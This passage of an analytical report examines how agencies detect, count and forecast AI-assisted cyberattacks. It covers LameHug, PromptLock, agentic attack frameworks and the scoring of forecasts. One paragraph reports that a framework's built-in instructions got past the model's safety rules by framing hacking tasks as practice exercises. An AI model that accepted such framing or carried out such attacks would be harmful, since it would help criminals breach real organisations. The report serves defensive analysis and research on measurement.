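Academic involvement doesn't guarantee quality. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security published a working paper that attributed about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers objected that it listed nearly every major ransomware gang as an AI user without evidence, and the school withdrew it that autumn. For a while, two "80%" claims about different crimes were in circulation, and a hurried reader could have thought they supported each other.

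heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* describes how researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, tried the links in two ENISA reports from late 2025 and found that many did not work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. One supposed link to Microsoft's website contained the name APT29 for a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which suggested an AI model had invented the address. ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and said it had used AI for minor editing.

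According to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, the agency later corrected some of the links in a revised version. The log at the end of the Threat Landscape lists edits to the references in December 2025 and January 2026.

An error rate of 5% would mean about two bad footnotes in a section with 34. That is embarrassing for a public authority, but a broken link doesn't make the sentence it supports false. The 80% figure has the opposite problem. Its footnote names a real report with a matching number, so someone had to compare the summary with the source to catch the mistake, because clicking on every link would not have revealed it.

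### What the agencies can check for themselves

The best reason to use AI companies' reports is that only those companies have the logs. If a criminal plans an extortion campaign in conversation with Claude, the record is on Anthropic's servers, and no police force or security vendor would normally see it. An agency that refused to use company evidence would know very little about how attackers use commercial models.

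Agencies can also see more than companies publish. The NCSC takes expert input from industry, and a company can show officials details it would never make public. This helps address the complaint that public reports lack technical indicators, but it does less to make the evidence independent. If Anthropic privately briefs officials on a case it has already reported, the officials get more detail from the same source.

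Secret intelligence can provide evidence that neither an AI company nor a victim's security vendor could see in full. An agency that reads a hostile group's messages might learn that the group's hackers use a chatbot, what they use it for and whether they find it any good. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says its process includes evaluating the quality of information and exploring alternative explanations. That is the right procedure for a vendor's statistic, but readers have to trust that the Centre's analysts followed it for AI in particular.

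The dates offer some support for that trust. In January 2024, three weeks before OpenAI and Microsoft published their report on state-linked groups, the NCSC judged that attackers of every kind were already using AI. It published its forecast about fully automated attacks in May 2025, before Anthropic reported either of its major cases. Neither judgment can have relied on those reports, but both could have relied on private conversations with the same companies, or on security vendors, who had been describing criminal chatbots since 2023.

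Governments no longer have to rely on AI companies' claims about what AI can do, because they can test models themselves. These tests also don't depend on anyone's account of an attack. AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network, in a test that AISI designed and observed itself. AISI does still need AI companies to give it access to unreleased models or to switch off their safeguards.

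Laboratory tests, though, can't show how many gangs used AI last month or whether they stole more because of it. The agencies' own incident records cover the thefts, but a victim seldom knows what the thief typed into a chatbot. The public record of how criminals use AI still consists mainly of cases that a few companies have found and decided to publish.

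## Can investigators tell that AI was used in an attack?

Investigators can be sure an attacker used AI if they find instructions for a language model inside the malware, or if an AI company finds the attacker's requests in its logs. But they usually have only the victim's computers to examine, and a phishing email that AI helped write looks much like one that a person wrote alone. Official counts of AI-assisted attacks therefore depend heavily on where investigators look and what they accept as proof.

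### What each stage leaves behind

When the gang targeting the food distributor asks a chatbot who pays the distributor's invoices, the question goes from the gang's computer to an AI company, so the distributor's own systems don't record it. In March 2026 MITRE, an American non-profit, added an entry for this kind of research to ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), warns that much of this research happens where the target can't see it, and suggests that defenders concentrate on later stages, such as the break-in.

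A victim's investigators can examine a phishing email, but they can seldom tell from it how the attackers wrote it. The same is true of malware that attackers prepared with AI beforehand. Infosecurity Magazine described a criminal who used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware. A victim's investigators would have found the ransomware but not the requests to Claude.

| Stage | What AI might do | Trace on the victim's systems | Where better evidence might be |
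|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Research staff and suppliers | Usually none | AI company's logs |
| Social engineering | Write an email or clone a voice | The message, which seldom shows who or what wrote it | AI company's logs, gang's computer |
| Tools prepared beforehand | Write malware or an exploit | The code, without the prompts | AI company's logs, gang's computer |
| Tools that call a model | Produce commands during the attack | Prompts, access keys, traffic to the model | Logs of whoever runs the model |
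| Lateral movement | Choose and run hacking tools | Bursts of activity, many methods tried quickly | The attack framework's own records |
| Exfiltration | Choose files to steal, sort them later | Unusual outgoing traffic, but no trace of the sorting | Gang's computer |

In 2024 the agencies expected AI to help most with phishing, research on targets and sorting stolen data, which leave the least evidence that AI was used. Agentic attack frameworks leave much more. A history of AI-assisted attacks based on victims' records would therefore show very little AI use until those frameworks spread in 2026, even if criminals had been using chatbots every day since 2023.

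### LameHug and PromptLock

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware that used a language model while running. Attackers had emailed it to government bodies while posing as a ministry official, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) calls it the first known malware to build AI directly into an attack. The program sent written requests to an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba and hosted on Hugging Face. It then ran the commands the model returned, which collected documents and information about the computer.

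The descriptions were part of the program, so investigators could read them instead of guessing from its style. They were less sure who sent it. Security Affairs' *LameHug* quotes CERT-UA as linking the activity with "a moderate level of confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. MITRE's entry attributes it to APT28 without giving a confidence level.

LameHug is better evidence that attackers use AI than that AI helps them. Its requests to the model were fixed in advance, so its programmer could have written the commands into the program instead. However, the model may word the commands differently each time, which could make them harder for security software to recognise.

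A month later, on 27 August, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. It had found the ransomware's files on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The files contained prompts telling an open OpenAI model to write scripts that would search a computer, copy its files and encrypt them.

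PromptLock came from a laboratory at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and colleagues built it to show that language models could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they uploaded it during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, and that it didn't work outside the laboratory.

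iTnews also reported that ESET had taken the files for the work of criminals. But ESET's announcement had already called PromptLock a proof of concept, so the company's mistake was smaller than that account suggests. On 3 September ESET added a note about the university's prototype to its web page, and maintained that the files were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

The prompts in LameHug and PromptLock correctly showed that both programs used AI, but not who had written them or whether anyone had attacked with them. CERT-UA could link LameHug to an attack because it had the emails sent to Ukrainian officials. For PromptLock, ESET had only files that someone had uploaded, and it knew of no victim. PromptLock therefore belongs in a count of AI ransomware programs in 2025, but not in a count of ransomware attacks.

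The two programs would also leave different traces on a network. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, written for users of the company's security monitoring software, notes that traffic to Hugging Face's model service is abnormal in most organisations, so LameHug's requests to it stand out. They would be much harder to notice at a company whose programmers use the service all day. PromptLock was designed to use a model running locally, so defenders who watch only for traffic to outside AI services would miss it.

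### Speed, style and other indirect signs

In mid-November 2026, thieves took data on about 8,000 users from the university in Lugano, Switzerland. Ferrari (2026) reports in *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* that the university suspected an automated agent because its logs showed the intruder opening all the files at once. That is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script without AI can also open thousands of files at once.

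Adaptation is a better sign of AI than speed. Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the government's first announcement of such cases, describes agents that respond to a defence by switching to another known method of attack. Simple scripts don't respond to what they find, and people take longer than a second to do so. If the logs show an intruder changing approach dozens of times in a few minutes, and each change makes sense given the previous result, AI is the most likely explanation. Many victims don't keep logs detailed enough to show this.

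CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, lists three signs for defenders to watch for: high-volume bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Intruders who don't use AI can also leave all three. That overlap hardly matters to defenders, who should shut out the intruder either way, but an agency that used these signs to count AI-assisted attacks would include many that involved no AI.

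Writing style is even weaker evidence. The security vendor Darktrace reported that 33% of the malicious emails it saw in 2025 were longer than 1,000 characters, and took this as a sign that a language model had probably written them. But 1,000 characters is only about 170 words. If 25% of malicious emails were already that long before ChatGPT, AI could explain the increase of 8 percentage points, but not the whole 33%. The Columbia, Chicago and Barracuda researchers avoided this mistake by using emails from before ChatGPT as a baseline.

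Even a well-tested detector can become unreliable, because its error rates apply to the models, languages and kinds of email in the test, and criminals can change all three. Honest people also write emails with AI, so AI authorship alone doesn't make a message suspicious.

Coding style is also weak evidence of AI use. Neat comments and textbook structure may suggest that a model wrote the malware, but criminals also copy tidy code from the internet, and anyone can tell a model to leave out comments. Style can help investigators judge whether two programs have the same author, but AI weakens that method too. Threat analysts told Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes them harder to identify by their tools.

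Investigators might also infer AI use when an unskilled attacker suddenly does something difficult, but they need to know how skilled the attacker was before. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a year of Anthropic's investigations into misuse and questioned the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. If AI can supply both, an investigator may mistake a novice using a good model for an experienced gang.

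### Logs and seized machines

AI companies' logs are the most direct evidence of AI use available without an arrest, but they cover only models the companies run themselves. The NCSC has seen attackers buy access through illegal resellers. The company may then see one account used by many people and not know which of them carried out an attack.

The attacker's instructions to a model can show how much of an attack a person did. Johnson reports a case from CrowdStrike, an American security company, in which someone chose a health care organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in. Eric Loui, an analyst at the company, stressed that the instructions were basic. The attacker didn't tell the model how to research the target or which services to try, and after 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The victim's records alone would probably not have shown how little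 the person contributed.

Italy's cyber security agency had similarly detailed evidence about another framework. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that this framework ran six agents, one to assign tasks and check the results and five to do the work. Its built-in instructions told the model to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises, which got around the model's safety rules. The agency probably learned this from the software itself, since a victim's logs would be unlikely to show how the agents divided the work.

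An attacker's seized computer could be the best evidence of AI use. If the attacker used an agentic framework, the computer may hold a record of every command and show where a person stepped in. It could also show AI use that never touched a victim's systems, such as hours of research with an open model. But police seize few such machines, often long after the attack, and careful attackers delete the records. The attackers police catch may also be less skilled than those they don't, so their machines are a poor guide to how attackers in general use AI.

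### What official records show

ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives investigators a common vocabulary, has only recently had categories for this kind of AI use. The security company Positive Technologies reports in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* that the 2026 edition added one category for querying public AI services and another for generating written or audio-visual content. Older reports couldn't use these categories, so a rise in how often they appear after 2026 would partly reflect their addition to the catalogue.

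The new categories also miss some cases. MITRE lists LameHug's requests to a language model under a general technique for communicating through web services. The entry's text makes the use of AI clear, but a researcher who counted only the AI techniques would leave out LameHug, which MITRE calls the first malware of its kind.

Other records cover AI harm in general. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, discusses whether PromptLock was an incident or only a hazard, and notes that it hadn't caused actual harm. This distinction is useful for a laboratory prototype, but not for a real ransomware attack when nobody knows whether the criminals used AI.

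Investigators can't rely on incident forms to tell whether AI was used in an attack, because victims can report only what they know. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI has a clear criterion, but it leaves out victims who never suspected AI.

| Agency | What it counts or describes | Number given | How it decides that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints in 2025 that mention AI | 22,364 | The complaint mentions AI |
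| Swiss NCSC, as reported by Ferrari | Institutions attacked with AI agents, by 2 December 2026 | 10 | None given |
| CISA | Incidents involving agentic frameworks, as of November 2026 | "Numerous" | None given |
| NCSC (UK), as reported by Johnson | AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 | "A marked rise" | A description of typical behaviour, such as rapid attempts on every internet-facing system |

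CISA defines the frameworks, but its definition doesn't specify how much evidence an investigator needs to conclude that someone used one. One investigator might require a file from the framework, while another might accept a burst of activity at three in the morning, so their counts could differ severalfold for the same attacks.

### How errors distort a trend

In an invented example, a country has 1,000 serious attacks a year. Its investigators correctly identify 30% of the AI-assisted attacks and wrongly label 5% of the others as AI-assisted.

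| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really involved AI | 100 | 400 |
| Correctly labelled (30%) | 30 | 120 |
| Attacks without AI | 900 | 600 |
| Wrongly labelled (5%) | 45 | 30 |
| Total labelled AI-assisted | 75 | 150 |

The true share of attacks that involved AI quadruples, from 10% to 40%, but the reported share only doubles, from 7.5% to 15%. In the first year, 45 of the 75 attacks that investigators label as AI-assisted did not involve AI.

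The general relationship is

reported share = 0.05 + 0.25 × true share

Even if no attacker used AI, the country would report 5%. If every attacker used it, the country would report only 30%.

The same reported figures could also arise if attackers' use of AI had not changed. Suppose the true share stays at 10%, but a publicity campaign makes investigators look harder. They now recognise 60% of the AI-assisted attacks and wrongly label 10% of the rest as AI-assisted. That gives 60 correct labels and 90 wrong ones, again 150 in total, so the reported share still doubles from 7.5% to 15%. Nobody could tell from the annual totals whether attackers or investigators had changed.

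### What to make of silence

If investigators miss most AI-assisted attacks, the absence of known cases says little about whether one has happened. For example, an analyst might think there is a 30% chance that a fully automated attack has already taken place. If it had, there would be a 30% chance that someone would have recognised it and made it public. With no public case, the analyst should lower the estimate only slightly:

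(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70) ≈ 23%

If investigators would have recognised such an attack 90% of the time, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 4%. The size of the reduction depends almost entirely on the detection rate, and nobody has published a figure for that.

A lack of public reports is better evidence against a claim that such attacks are common. If ten had happened, each with an independent 30% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 3%. But the chances may not be independent. If all ten attackers used the same hard-to-detect method, investigators could easily miss every attack.

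A lack of recent reports is even weaker evidence, because victims take time to discover intrusions and agencies take time to notice that many of them look alike. The NCSC dated one rise to September but didn't report it until late November, possibly because of these delays.

### What to make of a sudden rise

By the time agencies reported a rise in agentic attacks in November 2026, investigators had also become more likely to find them. Google Cloud's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave companies guidance on the frameworks on 30 October, and within about a month agencies in Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States had issued warnings. By November, companies therefore had good reason to use "agentic" for intrusions they would have called "automated" in August.

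Some of the agencies' actions will raise the counts. The FBI began a public campaign on the frameworks at the end of November, and its director, Kash Patel, listed better reporting among the campaign's aims, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). The Swiss centre gave operators of critical infrastructure technical indicators for detecting these tools. Both steps are sensible, but the Swiss indicators could make critical infrastructure appear to be a growing target simply because its operators know what to look for.

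Early counts can change quickly, as they did in Switzerland. On 24 November, the Swiss agency announced that attackers had succeeded in every case it knew of, and Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) put a 100% success rate in its headline. Two days later, The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) reported five attacks, about four of them successful. By 2 December the total was ten attacks, three of them successful.

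The apparent success rate fell from 100% to 30% in eight days, probably because victims notice and report successful break-ins first. Failed attempts turn up later, when people search for them. This doesn't explain why the number of successes also fell, from four to three. The agency may have reclassified a case, or one of the press reports may have been wrong. The kinds of victim also differ, since the earlier report mentioned electricity, water and telecommunications providers, while Ferrari's later breakdown consists of six cantonal authorities, two financial companies, an IT provider and an educational institution.

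Ten cases are also very few. Inside IT's *Meldungen von Cybervorfällen beim Bund erreichen Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that the Swiss agency received 1,587 voluntary reports of all kinds in a single week in the autumn. Most of the people who sent them would not have been able to tell whether AI was involved.

Counting the attackers' tools avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what victims notice. Researchers found 8,427 control panels for the Artex framework exposed on the internet, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the software was removed from GitHub, the site that hosted its code. The Swiss agency looked at several frameworks and found that the number of agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October.

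These counts are good evidence that the frameworks spread but weaker evidence of attacks, since security testers use the same software lawfully and one person can run several panels. The researchers counted internet addresses, so they could have counted a panel twice if it moved to a new address. They would also have missed careful attackers, who would hide their panels.

### What would narrow the gap

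The easiest improvement would be for agencies to publish their criterion for saying AI was used and to grade their evidence. They could call AI use "confirmed" if investigators have prompts, provider logs or the framework's own records, "probable" if the logs show fast and adaptive behaviour, and "suspected" if the only evidence is style or speed. They should also record whether anyone looked for signs of AI, because at present a careful search that found nothing can look the same as no search at all.

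The two error rates are harder to measure, but agencies could estimate both. To estimate how many AI-assisted attacks investigators miss, they could give investigators victims' records from a mix of attacks, including some that AI companies' logs confirm were AI-assisted, and count how many of those the investigators recognise. To estimate how often investigators wrongly conclude that AI was used, they could have the same investigators examine intrusions from before late 2022, when few criminals could have used a capable language model. Anthropic has already shared some of its results with Verizon, an American telecoms company, for Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as Guru and colleagues explain. This brings together evidence from AI companies and victims, but matching individual cases would require much closer cooperation.

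Better record-keeping by victims would also help. CISA recommends that organisations keep their logs on a separate, protected system and practise collecting forensic evidence. If the evidence survives, investigators can re-examine older attacks using the current criterion for AI use, so that a change in the criterion isn't mistaken for a change in the threat.

Even a fairly large test would leave a wide margin of error. Suppose investigators in the invented country recognise 30 of 100 confirmed AI-assisted attacks. Allowing for chance, their true success rate could be from about 22% to 40%. If they report that 15% of attacks used AI, and are known to wrongly label 5% of the attacks that did not, the true share of AI-assisted attacks could be from 29% to 59%. The test would also include only attacks that AI companies can see, so it would provide little evidence about gangs that run open models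 on their own computers.

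## How can a forecast written in words be scored?

To score a written forecast, a scorer has to decide what event would make it true, by when, and what number its probability word stands for. These choices can affect the score as much as the events do, so the scorer should make them before looking at what happened and publish them with the results.

### A procedure others can repeat

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a method for scoring political forecasts that also suits judgments about AI and hacking. The steps below adapt that method and add some rules from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014).

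1. Extract every forecast from the document by a written rule. Count a forecast once, even if it appears in both the summary and the main text, and set aside statements about the present.
2. Split sentences that make more than one claim.
3. Record the exact words, the type of attacker, the publication date and the deadline. If the deadline is ambiguous, record both readings.
4. Write down what would count as "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and which sources will decide it.
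5. Ask two people, working separately, whether each event happened. Don't show them the forecasts.
6. Convert the probability words to numbers with the agency's own yardstick.
7. Calculate the scores and publish the whole list, including the forecasts that nobody could resolve.

For example, in May 2025 the NCSC wrote that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, "increasing the volume of attacks" on systems without the latest fixes. That sentence contains a forecast about ability and another about volume. The entry for volume could look like this:

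| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | More attacks on systems that lack available fixes |
| Attackers | All types |
| Published | 7 May 2025 |
| Deadline | 1 January 2027; alternative reading, 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | Almost certainly: 95 to under 100%, midpoint 97.5% |
| Yes | A named set of incident records shows more such attacks in the last full year before the deadline than in 2024 |
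| No | The same records show no increase |
| Can't tell | The records don't separate these attacks from others |

Even under these criteria, a "yes" wouldn't show that AI caused the increase.

Good criteria for scoring a forecast take work to write. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) give the invented example of a report that warns of "widespread fighting" between two groups. They turn the warning into a question about whether, before a fixed date, there will be a week in which at least 100 people from the two groups die, including at least 10 from each. Anyone can check the answer, but the question is narrower than the original warning, so 60 deaths a week for a year would count as "no".

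How often coders agree shows how clear the criteria are. Mandel and Barnes' two coders agreed on 90% of a shared sample, and Lehner and colleagues' raters agreed 79% of the time. High agreement can be misleading if nearly every answer is "yes". Two people who each answered "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the items.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

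Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An "unlikely" read as a probability of 0.30 scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The table gives the score for each British term at the midpoint of its range, with the scores for the two ends in brackets.

| Term | Midpoint | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
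|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0.025 | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.00) | 0.001 (0 to 0.003) |
| Highly unlikely | 0.15 | 0.72 (0.64 to 0.81) | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) |
| Unlikely | 0.30 | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.56) | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) |
| Realistic possibility | 0.45 | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.36) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.25) |
| Likely | 0.65 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.20) | 0.42 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Highly likely | 0.85 | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) | 0.72 (0.64 to 0.81) |
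| Almost certain | 0.975 | 0.001 (0 to 0.003) | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.00) |

Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. An analyst who believes an event has a 30% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30. Without the squaring, the same analyst would expect 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for saying 0%, so exaggerating would improve the score. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts about particular situations* nevertheless found that a skill score based on unsquared errors came closer to what decision-makers care about. That may be a good reason to report both kinds of score, but not to reward analysts by the unsquared one.

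Published Brier scores aren't always comparable. The American intelligence community's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015, described in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, used a version that adds the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the version that counts only the error on "yes", so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

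### Using the whole range

Suppose an agency calls ten events "unlikely" and three of them happen. At the midpoint, the average score is

(3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21

If the analysts meant 25% every time, or 35% every time, their average score is just over 0.21. But they may have meant different numbers for different events. If they meant 35% for the three events that happened and 25% for the other seven, their score should be 0.17. If they meant the reverse, it should be 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

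The score should therefore be reported as 0.21, with a range of 0.17 to 0.25. If another agency scores 0.19 on the same events, nobody can say which did better. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) proposes a more formal solution, a generalised Brier score for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability.

A scorer also has to choose whose probabilities to assign to the words. Lehner and colleagues asked several readers what probability each document implied and took the average. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, suggested the midpoints of the official ranges as one alternative. Midpoints are better for judging the analysts, who know the official ranges, while readers' numbers are better for judging what the public learned. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic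 intelligence forecasts*, found that Canadian forecasts were substantially less accurate when users relied on their own interpretation of the words. If the official number is right on average, using a reader's number instead worsens the average score by the square of the gap between them, so reading "realistic possibility" as 60% instead of 45% adds about 0.02.

### Calibration, discrimination and safe claims

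A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, because the forecast is the same for wet days and dry days.

The average Brier score combines the two:

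average Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

The variance depends only on how often the events happen. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of them happen, and zero when all or none do.

An agency can score well by making safe claims. If it publishes twenty "almost certainly" forecasts that any informed person would have made, and all come true, its average score is 0.0006 and it is well calibrated. But its readers have learned almost nothing, and because every event happened, the forecasts don't test whether the agency can discriminate between events that happen and events that don't.

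Adding safe claims to difficult ones can be even more misleading. If the agency publishes those twenty forecasts along with the ten "unlikely" ones, its average score improves from 0.21 to 0.07, although its difficult forecasts are no better. Measured discrimination also improves, because the agency gave high probabilities to twenty events that happened and low probabilities to ten that mostly didn't.

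### Skill against a simple baseline

A skill score corrects for this by comparing the agency with a simple rule that anyone could have followed:

skill = 1 − (agency's average score / baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does no better than the rule has a skill of 0.

One such rule is "present trends continue". It gives a 97.5% chance that something already happening when the agency published will continue, and a 10% chance that something that had never happened will happen. Three of the events in the ten difficult forecasts happened, so the rule scores 0.25 on them and the agency's skill is 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 16%. The agency's skill on all thirty forecasts is also 16%, because the rule does as well as the agency on the safe claims. Measured against a constant forecast of 50%, the agency's skill on the thirty would be 72%, nearly all of it from the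 safe claims.

The result depends on the rule. If the rule gave new events a 20% chance instead of 10%, the agency's skill on the ten difficult forecasts would fall from 16% to about 5%. A scorer should therefore choose the rule in advance and also show the results under at least one alternative.

For AI, "present trends continue" can mean either that ability stays the same or that it keeps growing at the same rate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most with some background in AI, who forecast the best AI score on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks. The best score was 35% when they answered, their median forecast was 62%, and the actual result was 82%. Their forecast was much closer than a forecast of no change would have been, but Epoch AI thought it was too low partly because some people hadn't extrapolated the existing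 trend. AISI's estimates of the length of hacking tasks AI can complete could provide a growth baseline for forecasts about ability, although AISI calls them inexact predictors of performance.

Experts don't always forecast better than a simple baseline. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that researchers gave their own trials an average 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.52, compared with 0.14 for a rule based on how often trials finish on time.

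### How intelligence forecasts have scored

Mandel and Barnes carried out the best-known test of this kind. They examined reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The secretariat is not part of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The analysts' internal drafts gave numerical probabilities for most forecasts, but the finished reports left those numbers out.

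The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Analysts had attached numbers to 1,943 of those forecasts, and two outside experts could clearly tell whether 1,562 of these had come true. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 remained.

The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases they were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which divides as follows:

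0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The analysts' skill was about 69%, measured against a rule that always gives the overall frequency of events, which would score 0.240. A variance of 0.240 also means the outcomes were mixed, so the analysts hadn't just forecast events that were bound to happen. They separated events from non-events nearly as well on the forecasts that coders rated harder.

Their main fault was too much caution. Raising every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, and making matching changes at the lower end, would have cut their typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5. The result also held fairly well when Mandel and Barnes included forecasts they had first left out. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they added the ambiguous outcomes with partial credit, and to 0.097 when they instead treated vague words such as "could" as 50%.

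American results are more mixed.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Who supplied the numbers | Calibration error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel and Barnes | 1,514, Canadian government | The analysts | 0.016 |
| Lehner and colleagues | 187, American government and private publishers | Readers | 0.018 |
| Stastny and Lehner | 99, American government | Readers | 0.097 |

Lehner and colleagues scored 14 documents, including two National Intelligence Estimates, which are joint judgments by American intelligence agencies. Calibration was reasonable, but the average unsquared error on the Iraq estimate was 0.486, barely better than the 0.5 anyone can get by always saying 50%. The researchers thought such errors partly reflected what the documents covered, since writers with little space address difficult questions and skip the obvious ones. Leaving out obvious questions raises the average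 error, just as adding safe claims lowers it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts of 75% would have an average error of 0.375.

Stastny and Lehner found that only 8 of 24 events forecast at around 70% happened. Mandel calculated that the reports' average Brier score was 0.252, about the same as the score for always forecasting 50%. But he doubted that this measured the reports' own accuracy, because the readers had given their own forecasts just before estimating what each report implied, and the two sets of numbers were strongly correlated. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' estimates of what the report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points, so the reports must also have been unclear.

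Officials who answer on their own seem to be overconfident, unlike the Canadian analysts, who were underconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. Managers, and often colleagues, had reviewed the Canadian forecasts, and the analysts had to defend them, which may explain part of the difference.

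No comparable score seems to exist for published British assessments. Hetherington and Dear complained in *Assessing Assessments* that British military intelligence kept no record of how often its predictions came true. Since April 2020 the government has run Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials. It ranks participants by accuracy, according to *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. In 2023 its organisers agreed to compare forecasts on science and technology with an American programme, according to INFER (2023). So the British government knows how to score forecasts, and PHIA, which sets the yardstick for the NCSC's assessments, runs the tournament.

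A well-specified test already exists for AI-assisted attacks. In *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether such an attack would hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. An outage of at least two hours, for example, counted as disruption, and an attack counted as AI-enabled if the press described it that way. The 67 forecasters' final forecast was 4%, and the answer was "no", for a Brier score of 0.0016. That score is excellent, but a forecaster who simply assumed that new things seldom happen would have scored almost as well. The "no" also depends on investigators noticing when attackers use AI.

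### "More effective" and other comparisons

Nobody can observe how real attackers would have done without AI, so the best test of a forecast that AI will make attacks "more effective" is an experiment that gives AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* used a randomised trial in biology to score forecasts of how much language models would help. The forecasters had expected them to help much more than they did.

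Whether a study finds that AI helps people hack depends heavily on the study's date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier RAND study found no statistically significant uplift for people with AI assistance. It concludes that by April 2026, AI agents had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A scorer would mark a forecast of uplift wrong using the earlier study, but probably right using the later one. The criteria should therefore specify when the test must take place and which models it must include. Even then, an experiment shows only how much AI can help attackers, not how much it has helped them.

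A conditional forecast also needs a test for its condition. The NCSC's "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable applies only if defences lag. A scorer could define a lag as no fall in the average time operators take to install urgent updates. If that time falls, the forecast is void, and the scorer should leave it out. Mandel and Barnes set aside the 15% of judgments that were conditional. Anyone who does this should publish the share of judgments they exclude, because otherwise an agency could protect its record by attaching conditions to its riskiest forecasts.

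### Testing a ranking

Some judgments give a ranking instead of a probability. In January 2024 the NCSC's table of uplift ranked five stages of attack by how much AI would help novices, from most to least: social engineering, then reconnaissance and exfiltration (tied), then malware and other tools, then lateral movement. Five stages make ten pairs, and one pair is tied, so the ranking gives nine predictions of the form "this stage gains more than that one".

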